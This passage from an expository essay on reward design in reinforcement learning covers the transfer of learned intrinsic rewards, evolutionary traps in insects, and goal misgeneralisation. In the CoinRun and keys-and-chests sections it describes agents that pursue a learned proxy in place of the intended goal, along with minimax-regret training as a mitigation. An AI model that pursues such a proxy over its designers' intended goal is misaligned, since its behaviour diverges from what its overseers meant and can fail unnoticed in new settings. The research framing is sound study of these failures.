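The reward chosen in the Dark Room did about 3% worse in the Windy world than the reward chosen there, but it still produced more than twice as many worms as the fitness-based reward. The reward chosen in the Windy world did no worse in the Dark Room than the Dark Room's own reward. The rounded weights also did well in both worlds, and a designer who needs only rough weights can stop searching sooner.

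However, the two searches had found nearly the same weights, so swapping them changed little. Both worlds contain one place that the agent can't model and a way around it, and both used the same agent. Sorg and colleagues describe the result as small and preliminary. A harder test would put the worm inside the dark room, where a heavy penalty for model error might stop the agent from eating at all.

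### A reward learned over many lives

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, looked for a reward that would help a succession of new agents, whereas the learned bonus for Atari games improved one agent's training on one game. Each agent starts untrained, with a randomly drawn task, and its life lasts many episodes. A neural network takes in the agent's whole history, including its fitness-based rewards, and produces the internal reward, which is the only reward the agent learns from. The method adjusts this network to raise fitness over the agent's whole life, and only the network carries over to the next agent.

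An agent can update its behaviour thousands of times in its life, too many to trace the reward's effect through every update. The method traces the effect through a limited number of updates and uses a learned estimate of how much fitness the rest of the life will bring.

In one grid world, each life had a single hidden goal that stayed in the same place for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to go straight back to it. A visit-count bonus kept encouraging exploration even after agents had found the goal.

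Another world had three objects whose value changed from life to life. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. Agents with the learned reward avoided B, tried A and C in different episodes, and then kept to whichever was better. This is some evidence that an internal reward can still work when the sources of fitness change, at least when the reward depends on the fitness the agent has received so far. A fixed bonus for collecting A would have been harmful in about half the lives.

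When objects A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward turned negative shortly before each swap. Agents became less committed to the object they preferred and switched sooner. But the network had probably learned the swap schedule, so if the swaps came every 180 episodes, the same reward might weaken this commitment at the wrong time.

Zheng and colleagues then changed the agent by swapping left with right and up with down in its moves, or by adding four diagonal moves. They also gave the reward to Q-learners, which learn by a different method from the agents it was developed with. New agents could still learn from it in every case. The reward depended on how the agent's state changed, not on which action caused the change.

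For comparison, they tested two methods that pass on behaviour instead of a reward. MAML gives each new agent a starting policy that it can adapt quickly, and RL² gives it a network that has already learned how to act over a whole life. Both did badly when the moves were reversed, and neither could be used with the extra moves or the new learning method.

When nothing changed, RL² did better than the learned reward. Its agents could navigate from the first step, while agents with the learned reward had to start by moving at random. The transfer tests also changed only the agent's moves and how it learned, keeping the same three objects, with the same ranges of value, in a small grid.

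### Beetles and beer bottles

Animals provide evidence about larger changes in environment, because people have altered animals' surroundings faster than the animals' inherited preferences could adapt. Biologists call the result an evolutionary trap, in which an animal responds to a cue that used to accompany something good but now leads to something useless or harmful.

The best-known example comes from Western Australia, where male jewel beetles fly low over the ground looking for the large, flightless females. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes males trying to mate with beer bottles. Gwynne and Rentz laid four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it. *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* (Crew) adds that ants were biting one male as it clung to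 the glass.

Female beetles are golden brown and covered in small bumps. The beer bottles were a similar brown, and the dimpled glass near their base reflected light as the females do. The beetles ignored wine bottles of a different brown. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the beer bottle was an exaggerated stimulus, browner and shinier than any real female. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER*, nobody had studied whether the bottles affected the beetle population. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) reports that brewers later switched to smooth glass and the beetles lost interest.

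The response to exaggeration is easier to explain in mayflies, which find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. In *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) laid out different materials beside a Hungarian stream. At the busiest time, 166 mayflies landed in 30 seconds on a patch of shiny black plastic ten centimetres square, while none landed on patches of white plastic or aluminium foil of the same size. A female lays between 6,000 and 9,000 eggs, all of which die if she lays them on a road.

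Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) report in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* that natural water polarises 30% to 70% of the light it reflects, while artificial surfaces commonly polarise 80% to 99%. An insect that prefers stronger polarisation will therefore prefer a road over a stream. An artificial agent has the same problem if its reward rises with some cue, because it gets the most reward where the cue is strongest, even if nothing produced so strong a cue when the designer chose the reward.

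Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues set out trays as polarising traps beside water in Mexico, but most of the local dragonfly and damselfly species were not attracted to them. One possible reason is that these species also rely on other signs of water. If so, a designer might make a reward safer by basing it on several cues that are unlikely to fail at the same time.

Beetles and mayflies may be reacting to what they see, without learning from an internal reward. Taste is a closer comparison, and selection has changed it in some German cockroaches. Pest controllers used poisoned bait containing glucose, and some populations evolved taste cells that respond to glucose as a deterrent, so these cockroaches avoid the bait and survive.

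But Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid evolution of an adaptive taste polymorphism disrupts courtship behavior*, found that the new taste interferes with mating. A courting male offers the female a sugary secretion, and she has to feed on it long enough for him to take hold of her. Her saliva turns some of the sugar into glucose within seconds. Females that disliked glucose fed for less than 4 seconds at a time, compared with about 6 or 7 seconds for ordinary females in successful courtships, and they mated less often with ordinary males. When the researchers added fructose to the secretion, these females fed for longer and mated more often. The old taste for glucose had served two purposes, and changing it helped with one but interfered with the other. A designer who adjusts a reward to fix a single failure could easily disrupt another behavior that depends on that reward.

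### When the reward is right but the agent learns the wrong goal

An agent can also go wrong in a new environment when its reward is still correct. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

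Counting coins alone would hide the problem. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%.

The agent's two networks, one that estimates value and one that chooses actions, had learned different goals. The value estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight past that spot and through the wall all 114 times it got there.

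Langosco and colleagues found a similar failure in a maze where the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns points. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way for keys it couldn't use. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt proxies that are simpler than the real goal or give more frequent feedback. Singh and colleagues recommended proxies for limited agents partly because of these same features, so the features that make a proxy easy to learn from may also make an agent more likely to treat it as the goal.

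Goal misgeneralisation is different from a bad proxy. Suppose a designer uses a bad proxy, rewarding one vole for touching anything red. In a field scattered with red beads, it will collect plenty of reward but starve. A second vole, which illustrates goal misgeneralisation, gets its reward only for berries but has learned to head for red things because all the berries in its old field were red. It also runs to the beads, but they earn it nothing. With more practice, the first vole will get better at collecting beads, while the second will learn to ignore them.

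The CoinRun results don't contradict the evidence for transfer, because Sorg's and Zheng's agents learned in the world where the researchers tested them, so a useful reward could guide them there. The CoinRun agent had finished learning before the coin moved. A correct reward may come too late to help an agent that no longer learns, or one that could die of its first mistake.

### Training on the worst case

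More varied training helps. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, agents did much better when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But the designer has to know what to vary, and the levels that reveal a wrongly learned goal may be too rare to influence training.

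Suppose a mouse trains in 1,000 mazes, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 990 of them. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets an average score of 0.99 out of 1, leaving out any cheese it finds on the way. If training settles for any policy within 0.01 of the best, it may settle for this one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. They propose judging the agent by its regret instead:

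regret = best possible score in a maze − the agent's score in that maze

The mouse that runs to the corner has a regret of 0 in most mazes, where the cheese is in the corner, but 1 in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere. In training on worst-case regret, a second program, the adversary, looks for mazes where regret is high, and the agent practises on those. If the agent comes within some margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its average score is provably within the same margin of the best in any mixture of the mazes the adversary could choose.

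To test this, they varied the share of revealing mazes from one in ten to one in 100,000. With ordinary training, the mouse ran to the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods led it to the cheese when the share was 1%, and some did at lower shares. The most powerful version, which could edit existing mazes and knew the best possible score in each, worked at every share above zero in all three kinds of maze tested.

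That version relied on a separate program that solved each maze exactly, which few designers will have for a real task. The practical alternative estimates regret by comparing the agent's recent score with its best score in the same maze. In mazes with many keys and few chests, the agent seldom scored well by luck, so this method underestimated its regret. When combined with the maze editor, this method did worse in such mazes than ordinary training.

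Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes. Their method can therefore stop an agent from learning the wrong goal when the reward is good, but it can't fix a bad proxy reward and might lead the agent to pursue it more consistently.

A designer could still use the same standard to choose an internal reward. In the earlier example of reliable and shifting fields, a vole rewarded only for berries can collect up to 40 fewer berries a season than one that also gets a bonus for new ground, while the vole with the bonus can collect at most 10 fewer than the other. By this standard, the bonus is the better choice however rare shifting fields are, even when rewarding only berries gives a higher average harvest. But the designer has to think of including a shifting field.

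### Which features of a reward carry over

Recency, visit counts and model error all describe the agent's own knowledge and experience, so an agent can compute them in any world. This explains much of the success in the Dark Room and Windy worlds. A penalty for model error worked in both worlds, whereas a penalty for darkness would not have helped with the fan.

A feature that can be computed in every environment may still need to be rewarded in one and penalised in another. For prediction error, the choice depends on whether the agent can learn to reduce it. The agent in the Dark Room benefited from avoiding what it couldn't predict, because its model could never represent the room correctly. An agent whose errors would shrink with practice might do better to seek them out, as curiosity researchers recommend. Sequeira and colleagues' Pac-Man tests don't show whether the choice of reward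 or penalty carries over between environments, because the tests used new weights.

Rewards for particular objects seem to carry over well when only the agent changes. Agents in another of Zheng and colleagues' worlds needed a key to open any box. Those with the fitness-based reward never learned to open one, but the learned reward reflected the need to get the key first. This would be just as useful to an agent with different moves. Such a reward fails when the object no longer leads to what it used to, as happened with brown, shiny things for the beetles.

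### What a decisive experiment would vary

A good test would start with two rewards, one based on objects and one on the agent's own knowledge, chosen in the same worlds with the same amount of searching. The researcher would then fix the weights and change the world, the agent or the fitness function, one at a time. In each new setting, the fixed reward should compete with the fitness-based reward and with an internal reward chosen specially for that setting. The share of the possible gain that survives the move is

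(fixed − fitness-based) / (specially chosen − fitness-based)

where each term is the fitness an agent reaches with that reward. For the Dark Room reward in the Windy world, this is (0.0782 − 0.0335)/(0.0806 − 0.0335), or about 95%. A negative share would mean that the agent would have done better without the proxy.

For each reward, the new worlds should include some where it is likely to fail, such as ones with a worm inside the dark room, a random television or a harmless-looking object that has become poisonous. The researcher should also test new agents that learn in the changed world and trained agents that no longer learn. If only the trained agents fail, the problem is what they learned, not the reward.

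Two environments are far too few to test whether an internal reward chosen in one environment works in others. Such tests need a scale similar to that of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which examines whether researchers can predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from how they trained it. That study used more than 100 training procedures and tested the agents from each in over 250 new environments.
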